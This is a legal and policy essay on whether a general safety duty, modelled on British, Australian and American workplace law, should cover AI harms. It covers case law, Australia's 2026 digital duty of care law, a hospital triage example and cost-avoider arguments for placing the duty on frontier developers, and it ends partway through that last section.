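# A general safety duty for AI harms, and who should hold it

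## How a general safety duty works in workplace law

A general safety duty is a legal duty to keep an activity safe. It sets the required result and leaves the method to the duty-holder, the person or organisation that owes the duty. Britain rebuilt its workplace safety law on such duties in 1974, and Australia and several other countries followed. Under the older approach, a factory owner complied by fitting every guard on the regulator's list, but a general duty also requires the owner to deal with dangers the list doesn't cover.

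A similar duty might cover harms from artificial intelligence (AI) that no one is responsible for under existing AI laws. Those laws mostly apply to particular uses or to the largest models, so a system outside both groups can hurt people without anyone breaking those laws. Lawmakers would also have to decide who holds the duty, because several companies are usually involved from the training of a model to its effects on people. Both questions depend on the details of the workplace duty, and British courts have spent fifty years settling who owes it, to whom, and what counts as a breach.

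### Why Britain turned from rules to duties

By the late 1960s, British safety law had been building up piecemeal for more than a century. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), a retrospective on the reform, describes nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them. In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement. A new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Around 1,000 people died at work each year, and half a million were injured.

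In 1970 Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed a committee of inquiry under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board. He was a controversial choice because a tribunal had severely criticised him and the Coal Board over the Aberfan disaster of 1966, when a colliery waste tip slid onto a Welsh village and its school. His committee's report was published in July 1972. The same day, the new employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told the House of Commons that the committee wanted a single framework of legislation and a national safety authority (Hansard, 1972).

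The committee's complaint was partly about volume, but the deeper objection was that detailed rules look backwards. Parliament had tended to wait for a disaster and then legislate against that disaster. The committee gave Aberfan as one example and a mill fire in Keighley that killed eight people as another. With industrial technology changing quickly, it called keeping such a body of law up to date an "endless and increasingly hopeless task". It also found that only one in six of the accidents reported under the Factories Act, the main statute for factories, involved a breach of a specific regulation. Perfect compliance would have left the other five untouched. (That figure flatters the case for reform a little, since the accidents that a good rule prevents never show up in the statistics.)

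The Robens committee also thought that detailed rules taught managers and workers to see safety as somebody else's responsibility. *Safety and Health at Work* (Robens et al., 1972) concluded that there were "severe practical limits" to what outside agencies could achieve and called for "a more effectively self-regulating system". The committee thought the main responsibility lay with the people who create the risks and those who work with them.

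The Trades Union Congress, which represents Britain's unions, told the committee that it did not accept the case for replacing specific requirements with a general duty. It also wanted more inspectors and higher fines, and Ashton cites the historian Chris Sirrs's view that the committee dismissed this. The unions still thought the report's proposals were better than the existing system, and they joined the employers' confederation in pressing the government to legislate quickly.

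The result was the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which also created the regulator now called the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The Act added a general duty that applies alongside detailed regulations and covers whatever they miss. Ministers can still make regulations under the Act, and HSE can approve codes of practice, so a firm that handles asbestos has many specific requirements to follow.

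### Who owes what to whom

Section 2 requires every employer to look after the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. A precaution is reasonably practicable unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. The test comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and safety engineers have since quantified it with multipliers called disproportion factors.

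The section then lists specific requirements: safe machinery and systems of work, safe handling of substances, adequate training and supervision, a safe place to work, and safe ways in and out of it. The general duty extends beyond these examples. An employer must also write down its safety policy and consult its workers' safety representatives.

Section 3 extends the protection to people outside the employer's workforce, such as visitors, neighbours, passers-by and other firms' workers. An employer must conduct "his undertaking" so that it does not expose them to health or safety risks, again so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* interprets "undertaking" as enterprise or business. The section applies when there is a duty-holder, a risk to someone other than the duty-holder or its employees, and a link between that risk and the way the duty-holder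 conducts its business. It does not cover bad smells with no effect on health, ordinary poor workmanship, financial loss or unfair treatment, and many complaints about AI are of the last two kinds. Even with these exclusions, the section is so broad that HSE has a separate policy on when to enforce it.

Section 6 reaches further back, to the people who design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work. The current text of section 6 requires them to:

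- design and build the article so that it will be safe, so far as is reasonably practicable, whenever someone at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it;
- carry out the testing needed to achieve that;
- give customers adequate information about the intended use and the conditions for safe use;
- send revised information if a serious risk later comes to light.

Designers and manufacturers must also do research to discover the risks in their products and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. Makers and suppliers of substances have similar duties. According to HSE, the section applies where no more specific product law does, and it covers distributors, second-hand dealers and firms that hire out equipment.

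Parliament recognised in 1974 that a chain of firms can contribute to one accident, and several parts of section 6 divide responsibility among them. A supplier answers only for matters within its control. It need not repeat tests that someone else has done if it is reasonable to rely on them. If a customer promises in writing to take steps that will make the article safe, the promise relieves the supplier of its design duty to whatever extent is reasonable. But an importer cannot escape responsibility for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did by relying on such a promise or by arguing that the matter was outside its control.

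The section has also become stricter on makers when customers misuse their products. The 1974 wording required a maker to ensure that an article was safe "when properly used", and use that ignored the maker's safety information did not count as proper. An amendment in 1987 replaced that phrase with a requirement that the article be safe whenever it is used, although courts still take the maker's information and advice into account. The amendment also added an exception for risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

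### Who has to prove what

Section 40 gives these duties their force by reversing the usual burden of proof. Once a prosecutor has shown that a duty-holder failed to ensure safety, the accused must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, explained how this applies to sections 2 and 3 in *Chargot* (2008), a case about a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned. The prosecution must prove that the employer did not achieve the result the duty requires, but it does not have to identify the particular thing the employer should have done.

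*R v EGS Ltd* (2009), a prosecution over an electric gate, shows how far the duty extends. In April 2006 a nine-year-old boy was visiting his grandparents in a new block of flats. He leaned through a 160-millimetre gap between the driveway gate and its pillar and pressed the exit button on the inside. The gate opened, narrowing the gap, and crushed him. Three firms faced separate charges under section 3: the main contractor, the company that made and hung the gates, and EGS, a small company that had fitted the electrical parts.

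The trial judge dismissed the section 3 charge against EGS. A supplier testified that putting the button there was common practice, and an HSE specialist inspector agreed that no standard forbade it. EGS's director said the company had played no part in the change to the pillar that produced the gap. The judge concluded that EGS could not have foreseen the risk and that there was no adequate link between its conduct and the accident.

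The Court of Appeal disagreed on nearly every point and sent the charge back to trial. The prosecution had to prove only that EGS exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, not that EGS could have foreseen the risk or that it caused the death. A gap wide enough for a child to reach the button was sufficient by itself to give the company a case to answer. Unforeseeability might still help a defendant under section 40, but the defendant has to raise and prove it.

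EGS was one of several contributors to the danger. It had broken no standard on where to put the button, and it was following the custom of its trade. Specific rules alone would have given it little guidance on the button. The case also shows why employers might find the general duty uncomfortable, since a firm may not learn what the law required of it until after a child has died.

The duty does not extend to the ordinary hazards of life. In *Chargot* Lord Hope cited the case of a headmaster whose conviction the Court of Appeal had quashed after a pupil fell from a playground step, because the school had not exposed the child to any real risk. He also said that under sections 2 and 3 the prosecutor need only prove the unsafe result, while under sections 4 to 6 the prosecutor must identify how the accused fell short. Anyone borrowing the model would have to choose between these two requirements.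 Under the existing rules, a supplier is in a noticeably easier position than whoever runs the activity.

### A breach without an injury

The offence is exposing people to risk, so a duty-holder can commit it without hurting anyone. The leading case is *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum*. Cooling towers on one of the museum's buildings contained the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease, a severe and sometimes fatal pneumonia that people catch by breathing in contaminated droplets. Nobody had fallen ill, and the trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public.

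The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in March 1993. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that the court took "risk" to mean the possibility of danger, and thought that requiring actual danger would mean the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act. If inspectors had to wait until someone inhaled the bacteria, they would mostly be too late to prevent harm.

Prosecution is harder when no accident has happened, though. After an accident, the facts are often enough to show that there was a risk, as Lord Hope said in *Chargot*. Without one, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and bring evidence that it existed. That is easier with a known bacterium in a water tank than with a danger that nobody has yet measured, and most of the severe harms that people fear from AI involve dangers of the unmeasured kind.

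### Work done by somebody else

*R v Associated Octel* settled whether a company can leave its duty to a contractor. Magrath (1996) sets out the facts in The Independent's *Law Report*. Octel ran a large chemical plant at Ellesmere Port, in north-west England. During the annual shutdown in June 1990, it brought in a specialist firm to repair a tank lining. Mr Cuthbert, an employee of the firm, was cleaning the lining with acetone, a highly flammable solvent, which he kept in an old paint bucket. His light bulb broke and the vapour ignited, burning him badly.

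Octel argued that the repair was the contractor's undertaking, and that Octel could not be liable under section 3 because it had no right to control how an independent firm did its work. The House of Lords unanimously rejected this. Lord Hoffmann said that Octel had confused liability for someone else's wrongs with a duty that the law places on the employer itself. Octel's undertaking was running a chemical plant, and having the tank repaired was part of running it. Octel therefore had to set whatever conditions were reasonably practicable to keep the work safe.

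It mattered that Octel already had a way to set precautions for its contractors' work. Contractors on the site had to fill in a form for every job, and Octel's engineers were supposed to consider what precautions the job needed. The Crown's evidence was that the engineers did this perfunctorily. Octel had given Mr Cuthbert protective clothing and a mask, but no closed container for the acetone, no special air lamp and no forced ventilation.

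Control still matters after the decision. HSE regards a duty-holder's control over the conditions and place of work as "very important" in deciding whether an activity belongs to its undertaking, though not decisive in every case. The question depends on the facts and normally goes to the jury. Octel was an easy case because the tank was on the company's own site. The question is much harder when a company's product is in use in a customer's business, on premises the company has never visited. Britain has section 6 mainly for that situation.

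### Australia and the United States

Australia took up the Robens approach early. South Australia passed a statute influenced by it in 1972, two years before Britain did. For decades each state and territory kept its own version, but every jurisdiction except Victoria has now enacted a common text, the model Work Health and Safety Act of 2011.

The main difference between the model Act and the British Act is who holds the duty. Section 3 of the British Act applies mainly to employers, while section 19 of the model Act binds a "person conducting a business or undertaking", whether or not that person employs anybody or makes a profit. So far as is reasonably practicable, such a person must ensure the health and safety of the workers it engages and of any others whose work it influences or directs, and must ensure that the work does not put other people at risk. "Worker" includes contractors,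 subcontractors, agency staff and volunteers, so the duty to workers would have covered Mr Cuthbert without any argument about whose undertaking the repair was.

Designers, manufacturers, importers, suppliers and installers have their own duties, and further rules apply when several people owe the same duty. Australian law is more lenient towards defendants than British law in one respect. The prosecution must prove that the accused failed to do something reasonably practicable, and there is no equivalent of section 40.

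American law also has a general duty, but it is much narrower. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 relies mainly on detailed standards issued by a federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Section 5(a)(1), known as the general duty clause, supplements these standards. It requires each employer to give its employees work and a workplace "free from recognized hazards that are causing or are likely to cause death" or serious physical harm to those employees.

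The American clause is narrower than the British Act in almost every phrase. It binds only employers, so the maker of a dangerous machine has no duty under the clause to the people who operate the machine. It protects the employer's own staff but not the public near a contaminated cooling tower. It does not cover minor injuries. The hazard must also be "recognized", meaning that the employer or its industry already knows about it, and the regulator has to show that there was a feasible way to reduce it. In *EGS* the British court held that a firm could have a case to answer over a danger it had not noticed. An American employer in the same position could reply that nobody in the trade regarded the button as a hazard. There have still been attempts to narrow the clause further.

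For a new technology, the largest difference is probably the word "recognized." A duty limited to recognized dangers applies only once an industry has acknowledged them, whereas the British duty applies from the start and requires the firm to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

### A duty is not a claim for damages

The general duties exist to prevent harm, and a regulator enforces them on behalf of the public. Octel's conviction therefore did not in itself compensate Mr Cuthbert for his burns. An injured person who wants compensation has to bring a separate civil claim, usually in negligence, and prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury.

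Under section 47 of the British Act, breach of the general duties in sections 2 to 7 gives nobody a right to sue, but any right to sue that exists apart from the Act survives. Since 2013, breach of the detailed regulations has also given no right to sue unless ministers provide otherwise. The Australian model Act gives no right to damages for breach of its duties.

The separation affects when the law can act and what anyone has to prove. A damages claim needs a victim, a loss and a causal link between the defendant's conduct and the loss. The Science Museum case had no victim, so no one could have sued the trustees for an injury. Under the Act, an HSE inspector can step in before anyone is hurt, by serving an improvement notice, which orders a firm to put a breach right by a set date, or a prohibition notice, which stops a dangerous activity. Prosecution is the more severe option, with unlimited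 fines and, for individuals, up to two years in prison. Part of the trial judge's mistake in *EGS* was to treat the prosecution as a claim for damages, which led him to look for causation and remoteness.

Strict liability, the duty to pay for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, is a compensation rule. It can make a firm more cautious, because the firm expects to pay for any harm it causes, but it gives an inspector nothing to enforce before harm occurs. A country can have both a safety duty and compensation rules, and in Britain an employer may face a prosecution and a civil claim over the same accident.

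### The AI supply chain

An AI system also reaches the people it affects through a series of organisations, and we need terms for them before we can say where a duty should fall. For example, a hospital might use a tool that drafts instructions for patients going home. A chip maker and a cloud computing company supply the computing power, and publishers and data firms supply text. The developer is the organisation that uses these to train a general-purpose model, which can write both computer code and letters about medication. It sells access to the model over the internet.

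A software company, the deployer, then builds the model into a product. It connects the model to the hospital's patient records, writes the standing instructions for what sort of letter to produce, and chooses what checks to run on each draft. The hospital is the user, the organisation that puts the finished system to work. It decides which wards will have the tool and whether a nurse must read every letter. The patient who follows the letter is outside the chain, much like a passer-by near the Science Museum's towers.

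"Upstream" means nearer to the training of the model and "downstream" nearer to the patient. Developer, deployer and user are roles rather than types of company, so one company can have several. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the deployer, and a member of the public who types in a question is the user. A deployer may also adapt a model with further training on its own data. The European Union's AI Act uses different terms, which causes some confusion. It calls the developer a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital, a "deployer".

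The developer resembles the machine maker in section 6, and the hospital resembles the employer who runs the machine under section 3. But a manufacturer loses control of a lathe once it ships, whereas a developer that sells access over the internet keeps the model on its own computers. It can watch for misuse, change how the model behaves or cut off a customer at any time. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, has even less control over it than the lathe maker has over the lathe.

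Suppose one of the hospital's letters gives twice the right dose of a blood thinner. The developer might have trained the model to copy figures more reliably, or warned its customers how often it gets them wrong. The software company could have had the tool compare each dose with the prescription on file, and the hospital could have had a nurse check the letter. But the developer has never seen this hospital's records, the software company cannot retrain the developer's model, and the nurse may not know that a fluent, tidy letter needs checking.

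## The case for a duty shared by everyone with control

In the blood thinner example, the developer, the software company and the hospital could each have prevented the overdose by a step that the other two could not take. A law with a single duty-holder would not require most of those steps. A shared duty would bind all three organisations, each to the extent of its control. Australian firms already work under such a rule whenever several of them share a job.

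### How Australian law shares a duty

Four sections of the model Work Health and Safety Act deal with shared responsibility. Section 14 prevents anyone from transferring a duty. A builder can hire a scaffolding firm and require it by contract to work safely, but the builder keeps its own duty to the people who climb the scaffold. A contract term transferring that duty has no legal effect.

Section 15 allows one person to hold several duties. A company that designs a conveyor belt and then runs it in its own factory has a designer's duty and an operator's duty, and a good design does not excuse careless operation. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public would be in the same position.

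When several people hold the same duty, section 16 requires each to meet the full standard, within the limit of that person's "capacity to influence and control the matter". Suppose a labour-hire agency sends a temporary worker to a warehouse where forklifts are driven badly. The agency could not defend itself by showing that the warehouse was mostly to blame. A court would ask whether the agency did what was reasonably practicable for an agency, such as visiting the site, checking the worker's training and withdrawing the worker if nothing improved.

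The section also requires a firm to act to the extent of the capacity it would have had "but for" any agreement that purports to limit or remove that capacity, so a firm cannot reduce its duty by signing away the right to inspect.

Section 46 requires everyone with a duty over the same matter to consult, cooperate and coordinate with the others, so far as is reasonably practicable. Failure to do so is a separate offence, so a firm can break the law by keeping quiet about a danger even if its own work was faultless.

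Because these rules depend on what a firm can do, they suit an industry where firms' roles change. A software company that retrains a model on its own data gains some control over how the model behaves, and its duty grows with that control. Nobody has to decide whether the company has become a developer.

### The American version

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also holds several firms responsible for one hazard, but it sorts them by role. Under OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), an inspector first works out which roles an employer has and then asks whether the employer did enough for those roles. If it did not, the inspector can issue a citation, the formal notice of a violation. There are four roles:

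- A creating employer caused the hazard. OSHA can cite it even if the only people in danger work for someone else.
- An exposing employer has its own staff in danger. If it has no authority to fix the hazard, it must ask whoever does, warn its staff and protect them in some other way. In extreme cases it must take them off the job.
- A correcting employer has the job of fixing the hazard, for example by maintaining the guardrails on a building site.
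- A controlling employer has general authority over the site. It must take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations, though it need not inspect as often as the firm it hired.

The worked examples in the policy are more useful for AI than the definitions. In one, an electrical subcontractor leaves an outlet without a ground connection, a fault nobody could see. OSHA would not cite the general contractor, which had inspected the site regularly, knew the subcontractor was competent and had asked whether the equipment was safe to use. In another, a general contractor repeatedly catches its painters working without fall protection and points this out each time, but does nothing more. OSHA would cite that contractor because it had the power to make the painters comply and never used it.

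In another example, a construction manager's contract gives it no authority over safety, but the manager still sets the schedule. A subcontractor asks to start later, after the guardrails are up. If the manager refuses, OSHA would cite it for the fall hazard despite the contract. An AI developer might similarly write into its terms that customers bear all responsibility for safety, while the developer alone decides when the model changes.

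The policy has lasted more than two decades despite numerous court challenges, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Workplace exposure*. But it spreads responsibility only for violations of specific OSHA standards. Under the general duty clause, inspectors can cite only employers whose own workers are exposed to the hazard. Because AI has few detailed standards, a copy of the American system would put nearly all the responsibility on the hospital.

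### Carrying the workplace model into AI

Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, had already adapted the British workplace duty for social media in the proposal behind the UK's Online Safety Act. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, Carnegie UK (2022) argued for using the same model for AI. When a company's use of AI harms workers, customers or bystanders, the company does not bear the full consequences of its decision. Regulators have long dealt with this by making firms responsible for the outcomes of their systems and processes. That approach works whether or not a process involves AI, so a company cannot avoid scrutiny by arguing that its technology is new.

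Carnegie UK also argued that Britain already had much of the law it needed. In 2018 it worked with a peer, Lord Stevenson, on a written question about whether the 1974 Act covered AI. Ministers answered that section 6, the duty on makers and suppliers, applies to AI and machine learning software, and that those firms are responsible for developing tests good enough to show that their products are safe. Carnegie UK complained that this answer had "languished in obscurity" while others speculated about new laws. It wanted existing regulators to keep the lead in their own sectors, with industry paying for any extra expertise the regulators needed.

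The argument for using workplace safety law as a model is stronger than the argument that existing law is enough. A ministerial answer does not bind a court, and this one predates the general-purpose AI models that developers now sell as a remote service. A court might doubt that such an AI model is an "article" that its developer supplies. Section 6 also concerns articles for use at work, so it gives little protection to a teenager who talks to a chatbot at home. Australian workplace law has a similar limit, although New South Wales now has a separate law on digital work systems.

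Fraser and Suzor, two Australian legal scholars, approach the problem through negligence law. Their *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) draws on systems theory, which safety engineers use to trace accidents to weak controls across a whole organisation rather than to one broken part. On this view, one can still look for fault in a long chain of companies by asking what each could have known and what it could have controlled. Negligence deals with harm that has already happened, so the argument does not by itself establish a duty to prevent harm, but the same two questions apply to such a duty.

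The hardest feature of the AI supply chain is that knowledge and control often sit with different organisations. A hospital sees the patient who was harmed but cannot change the model, and the developer who can change it may never hear about the patient. A duty based on control alone would let the developer plead ignorance. Section 46 matters because it also requires duty holders to seek out information and pass on what they know.

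### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia has now applied part of the workplace model to AI through its online safety law. In May 2026 the government published an issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care*, the government accepted in the paper that a service's obligations should depend on its risk and on its opportunity to reduce that risk "in the chain of service provision". This is close to the workplace rule about capacity to influence and control. In July ministers issued a joint statement on AI and consumer safety, and the law firm Gadens lists the duty of care first among the statement's five priorities.

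The Australian Government then released an exposure draft of its *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* on 8 September 2026. Section 26 required whoever is responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment, so far as is reasonably practicable. That meant protecting everyone in Australia from seriously harmful material and conduct, and protecting children from a wider range of material and from addictive design. The draft covered AI services that generate content as well as social media, search engines, app stores and hosting, according to Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*.

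The draft's definition of "reasonably practicable" follows the workplace Act almost item by item. A provider had to weigh the likelihood of the harm, its severity, what the provider knew or ought to have known about the risk and its remedies, and whether suitable remedies existed. It had to do this before it could consider cost, including whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Unlike the workplace Act, the draft also let a provider weigh a precaution's effect on users' privacy, under the same gross disproportion test.

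Each provider also had to write a risk assessment at least once a year, and again before any change that could introduce new risks. The assessment had to identify every reasonably foreseeable risk and the features that create it. For each precaution, the provider had to record how effective it expected the precaution to be and why. It had to keep the document for six years and hand it over within 30 days of a request from the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator.

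The maximum penalty for a breach was 60,000 penalty units, which Lander & Rogers put at A$21.84 million. Australian courts can fine a company up to five times the stated maximum, which gives the A$109 million that news reports described as the government's original figure.

The consultation closed on 22 September after only two weeks, and the House of Representatives passed the bill in October with 23 amendments (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee then examined it. The committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), describes disputes over how clear the main standard is, how much weight cost and privacy should have, and which services the bill should cover.

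The conservative opposition came out against the bill, so the government needed the Greens' votes. The government and the Greens struck a deal on 24 November, and Parliament passed the bill the next day, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The law takes effect in a year. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election, and the US ambassador has complained that the harms in the law are "vaguely defined".

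The Greens' deal raised the maximum fine to 5% of global revenue and gave individuals and groups a right to sue. In *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), law lecturer Tina Popa pointed out that the original framework had no dedicated route to compensation. The right to sue departs from the workplace model.

Parliament also passed a different standard from the one in the September draft. Online services must now "take appropriate action" to ensure a safe online environment (Information Age, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). The law still requires annual written risk assessments (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). The change of wording could matter because courts have spent decades working out what "reasonably practicable" requires, and "appropriate" has no comparable history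 in safety law.

The new law is an incomplete model for a shared duty covering AI in general. It binds many kinds of service, including AI chatbots, but each provider is responsible only for its own service. Unlike section 46, the September draft's provisions on the duty did not require providers to consult one another. The communications minister, Anika Wells, summed up her view as "If you build it, you should be responsible for its risks", which does not settle who counts as the builder when several firms assemble a product. The harms the law covers also come mostly from content and design, such as encouragement of suicide or endless feeds, so a medical system that misjudges a patient fits poorly.

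### A triage agent in a hospital

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI agent for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. An agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text. This one questions patients on a tablet, reads their records, assigns each an urgency category and reorders the queue. A software firm built the agent on a frontier model accessed over the internet. A woman having a heart attack may complain only of nausea and tiredness. If the agent ranks her as a minor case, she could wait for hours.

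If lawmakers applied the four Australian rules to AI, all three organisations would owe her a duty. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* already describes much of what they would need to do, though as advice. It recommends that the organisations in an AI supply chain document who monitors performance, who can intervene and how to report faults. Developers should share test results and known limitations, and the organisations that use a system should report problems back. For the triage agent, the duties might look like this:

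| Organisation | What it would have to do | What it would have to tell the others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model's medical reasoning, including how often it is confidently wrong. Keep old versions running long enough for customers to test new ones. Look for patterns in the failures that health customers report. | Test results, known weaknesses and uses it advises against. Advance notice of any change to the model. Serious failures at other hospitals. |
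| Software firm | Test the whole agent on past emergency cases, including unusual ones. Make it send unclear cases to a nurse. Stop it from lowering a category that a nurse has set. | To the hospital: error rates, the patient groups in its tests and the settings that must stay on. To the developer: failures that trace back to the model. |
| Hospital | Choose which patients the agent may assess. Give a nurse enough time to check its decisions. Compare its categories with what happened to patients. Keep a way of working without it. | To the software firm: near misses, how often nurses overrule the agent and any change to the records system. To patients: that software is ranking them, and how to ask for a nurse. |

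The last column may matter most. Suppose the developer releases a new version of the model that is better on average but asks fewer questions. The developer does not know that the missing questions matter in an emergency department. The software firm has tested only the old version. The nurses overrule the agent more often, but they attribute this to a busy week. Nobody has broken a specific rule, yet each organisation knows something that would have alarmed the other two. Under a duty to consult, the developer would have announced the change, the software firm would have tested the agent again, and the hospital would have reported the rise in overrulings.

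Section 46 requires consultation only so far as is reasonably practicable, and a developer with hundreds of thousands of customers cannot meet them all. Published notices and a working channel for reports would probably be enough for most customers, with closer contact for those in dangerous settings. The developer would have to ask customers whether they operate in such settings, for example by running an emergency department.

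None of the three would have to do all the safety work. The developer would not have to test the model on this hospital's patients, and the hospital would not have to understand how the model works internally. The duty also does not require a perfect agent, since triage nurses misjudge patients too, and some risk would remain after every reasonable precaution.

### Whether a duty on everyone binds anyone

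The main objection to a shared duty is that no firm will take responsibility for it. Each can assume that another is checking, and after an accident each can blame the rest. The High Court of Australia's decision in *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012) seems at first to support this objection.

Baiada processed chickens at a plant in Victoria. It hired one contractor to catch the birds on farms and another, Azzopardi Haulage, to truck them to the plant. One evening in December 2005, the catching crew's supervisor let an unlicensed worker load crates with a forklift. A stack got stuck, and the worker asked the truck driver, Mario Azzopardi, to help free it. As the forklift moved the stack, another fell on Mr Azzopardi and killed him.

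Victoria prosecuted Baiada for failing to provide a safe working environment, so far as was reasonably practicable. Baiada argued that the catching contractor controlled the forklift and that it could rely on experienced contractors for work it could not do itself. The jury convicted Baiada, but the judge had not told them that the prosecution needed to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that hiring apparently skilled contractors was not enough. Victoria's Court of Appeal recognised the mistake but upheld the conviction by a majority. In March 2012 the High Court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

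Four of the five judges wrote in joint reasons, which employers have quoted ever since, that "reasonably practicable" does not require an employer to take every possible step. Showing that Baiada could have done something that might have helped did not by itself show a breach. Victoria's statute is separate from the model Act, but lawyers have also read the decision as a guide to the model Act, as in Mondaq's *Can you trust your independent contractor with Work Health and Safety obligations?*. A hospital's lawyer could easily conclude from the case that the hospital can buy from a reputable software firm without checking further.

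The judgment does not support that lesson. The High Court rejected the idea that an employer is "entitled" to rely on contractors. Reliance is relevant only to what was reasonably practicable in the circumstances. All three appeal judges in Victoria thought the jury had been right to find that Baiada had contractual power to give safety directions. The High Court did not acquit Baiada, but held that a properly instructed jury had to decide whether relying on the contractors was enough.

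The Court of Appeal majority had thought the answer obvious, and its reasons show what would make reliance unreasonable. Neither contractor had special expertise in loading that Baiada lacked, the danger of the forklift was plain, the precautions were common sense throughout the industry, and safety instructions would have cost very little. Reliance would look much more reasonable if those facts were different. A hospital cannot test a frontier model's medical reasoning, for example, so it can sensibly rely on the developer and the software firm for that. But it cannot rely on either to put a nurse at the desk, just as Octel could not leave the precautions on its own site to its contractor.

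So a shared duty need not leave each firm simply trusting the others, but the objection still has some force in court. An Australian prosecutor must prove that a firm's reliance on others was not good enough, which could be very hard when three firms each hold their own technical records. Section 40 of the British Act would shift the burden of proof to the firm, which would struggle to meet it without a record of what it asked or told the others. Lawmakers who want a shared AI duty would do well to combine the Australian rules on sharing with the British burden of proof. This would be harsher on small software firms, which would have to defend themselves with far fewer staff and records than a frontier developer.

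Even then, parties further up the chain would probably carry more of the duty in practice, because those below would rely on them. A hospital can inspect a scaffolder's work, but it has little besides reputation and published test results to judge a model by. The less a hospital can check, the more reasonable it is for it to rely on the developer, and the more depends on the developer. Some lawyers and economists would instead put the duty only on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

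## The case for placing the duty on frontier developers

Only a few companies train frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Thousands of firms build products on each one, and every product inherits the model's faults. If all those firms share a duty, each has to guard against the same faults separately. Lawmakers could instead place the main duty on the developer, which would have to make the model safe, so far as is reasonably practicable, before anyone built on it. Firms building on the model would then owe little beyond what other laws already require.

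### The cheapest cost avoider

The economic argument for placing the duty on frontier developers comes from Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm accidents do and what people spend on avoiding them. He wanted the cost of an accident to fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, whether or not that party was to blame. Calabresi was writing mostly about who should pay after an accident, but his reasoning also applies to a duty to prevent accidents, because a regulator with limited time gets more safety by pressing the party whose precautions are cheapest.

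A hypothetical example shows how this favours placing the duty on the developer. Suppose a model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, and 4,000 clinics and software firms use it to handle prescriptions. Each customer has a 1 in 100 chance per year of an error that does $500,000 of harm, so the expected annual harm is $5,000 per customer and $20 million overall. The developer could prevent 80% of the errors by retraining and retesting the model for $2 million. Alternatively, each customer could spend $3,000 on its own dose check, which would catch 90% of its errors.

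| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Developer only | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| All 4,000 customers | $12 million | $2 million | $14 million |
| Developer and customers | $14 million | $0.4 million | $14.4 million |

The customers' checks work better than the developer's fix, and each customer would be right to build one if nobody else acted, since $3,000 would prevent $4,500 of expected harm. But the checks cost six times as much in total, because 4,000 firms are paying to solve one problem. Once the developer has acted, a check would prevent only another $900 of expected harm per customer. (A general safety duty might still require it. The duty excuses a precaution only when the cost is grossly disproportionate, and a little over three times the benefit may not be enough.)

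The example also assumes that the customers know about the fault. In a given year, 99 out of 100 of them would have no accident and no particular reason to suspect the model. A developer that collected reports from all the customers would hear of about 40 errors a year, enough to reveal a pattern.

The result depends heavily on how many customers share the fault. With the same figures, it is cheaper for customers to add the checks when the fault affects fewer than 800 of them. If the model confuses units of measurement only in the notes of a few specialist burns wards, those wards should probably add the check.

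Often nobody has the figures to work out who could avoid a harm most cheaply. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested that in doubtful cases the cost should fall on whoever could most cheaply get the right party to act if the cost had been put in the wrong place. A developer that sells access to its model has a contract with every customer, and it can refuse to serve a clinic that won't check doses. The clinic has no similar power over the developer.

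### What only the developer can see

Customers cannot take some precautions because these depend on information that only the developer has. This is the premise of the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American state legislatures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026. According to the bill's findings, frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to what makes a model safe or unsafe: how they designed it, what data they trained it on, how it performed in tests and what controls they built in. The bill concludes that developers are therefore best placed to prevent harm. It also finds that they routinely use their contracts to push liability onto customers who have little ability to test the model or protect people from it.

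A legislature that passed the bill would adopt these findings as its own, and the bill offers no evidence for them. The first is plausible, because a hospital can't see what data a model was trained on, what went wrong in the developer's safety tests, or which faults the developer knew about and didn't fix. But a hospital can test the model's answers on its own patients' records, and may do so better than the developer could.

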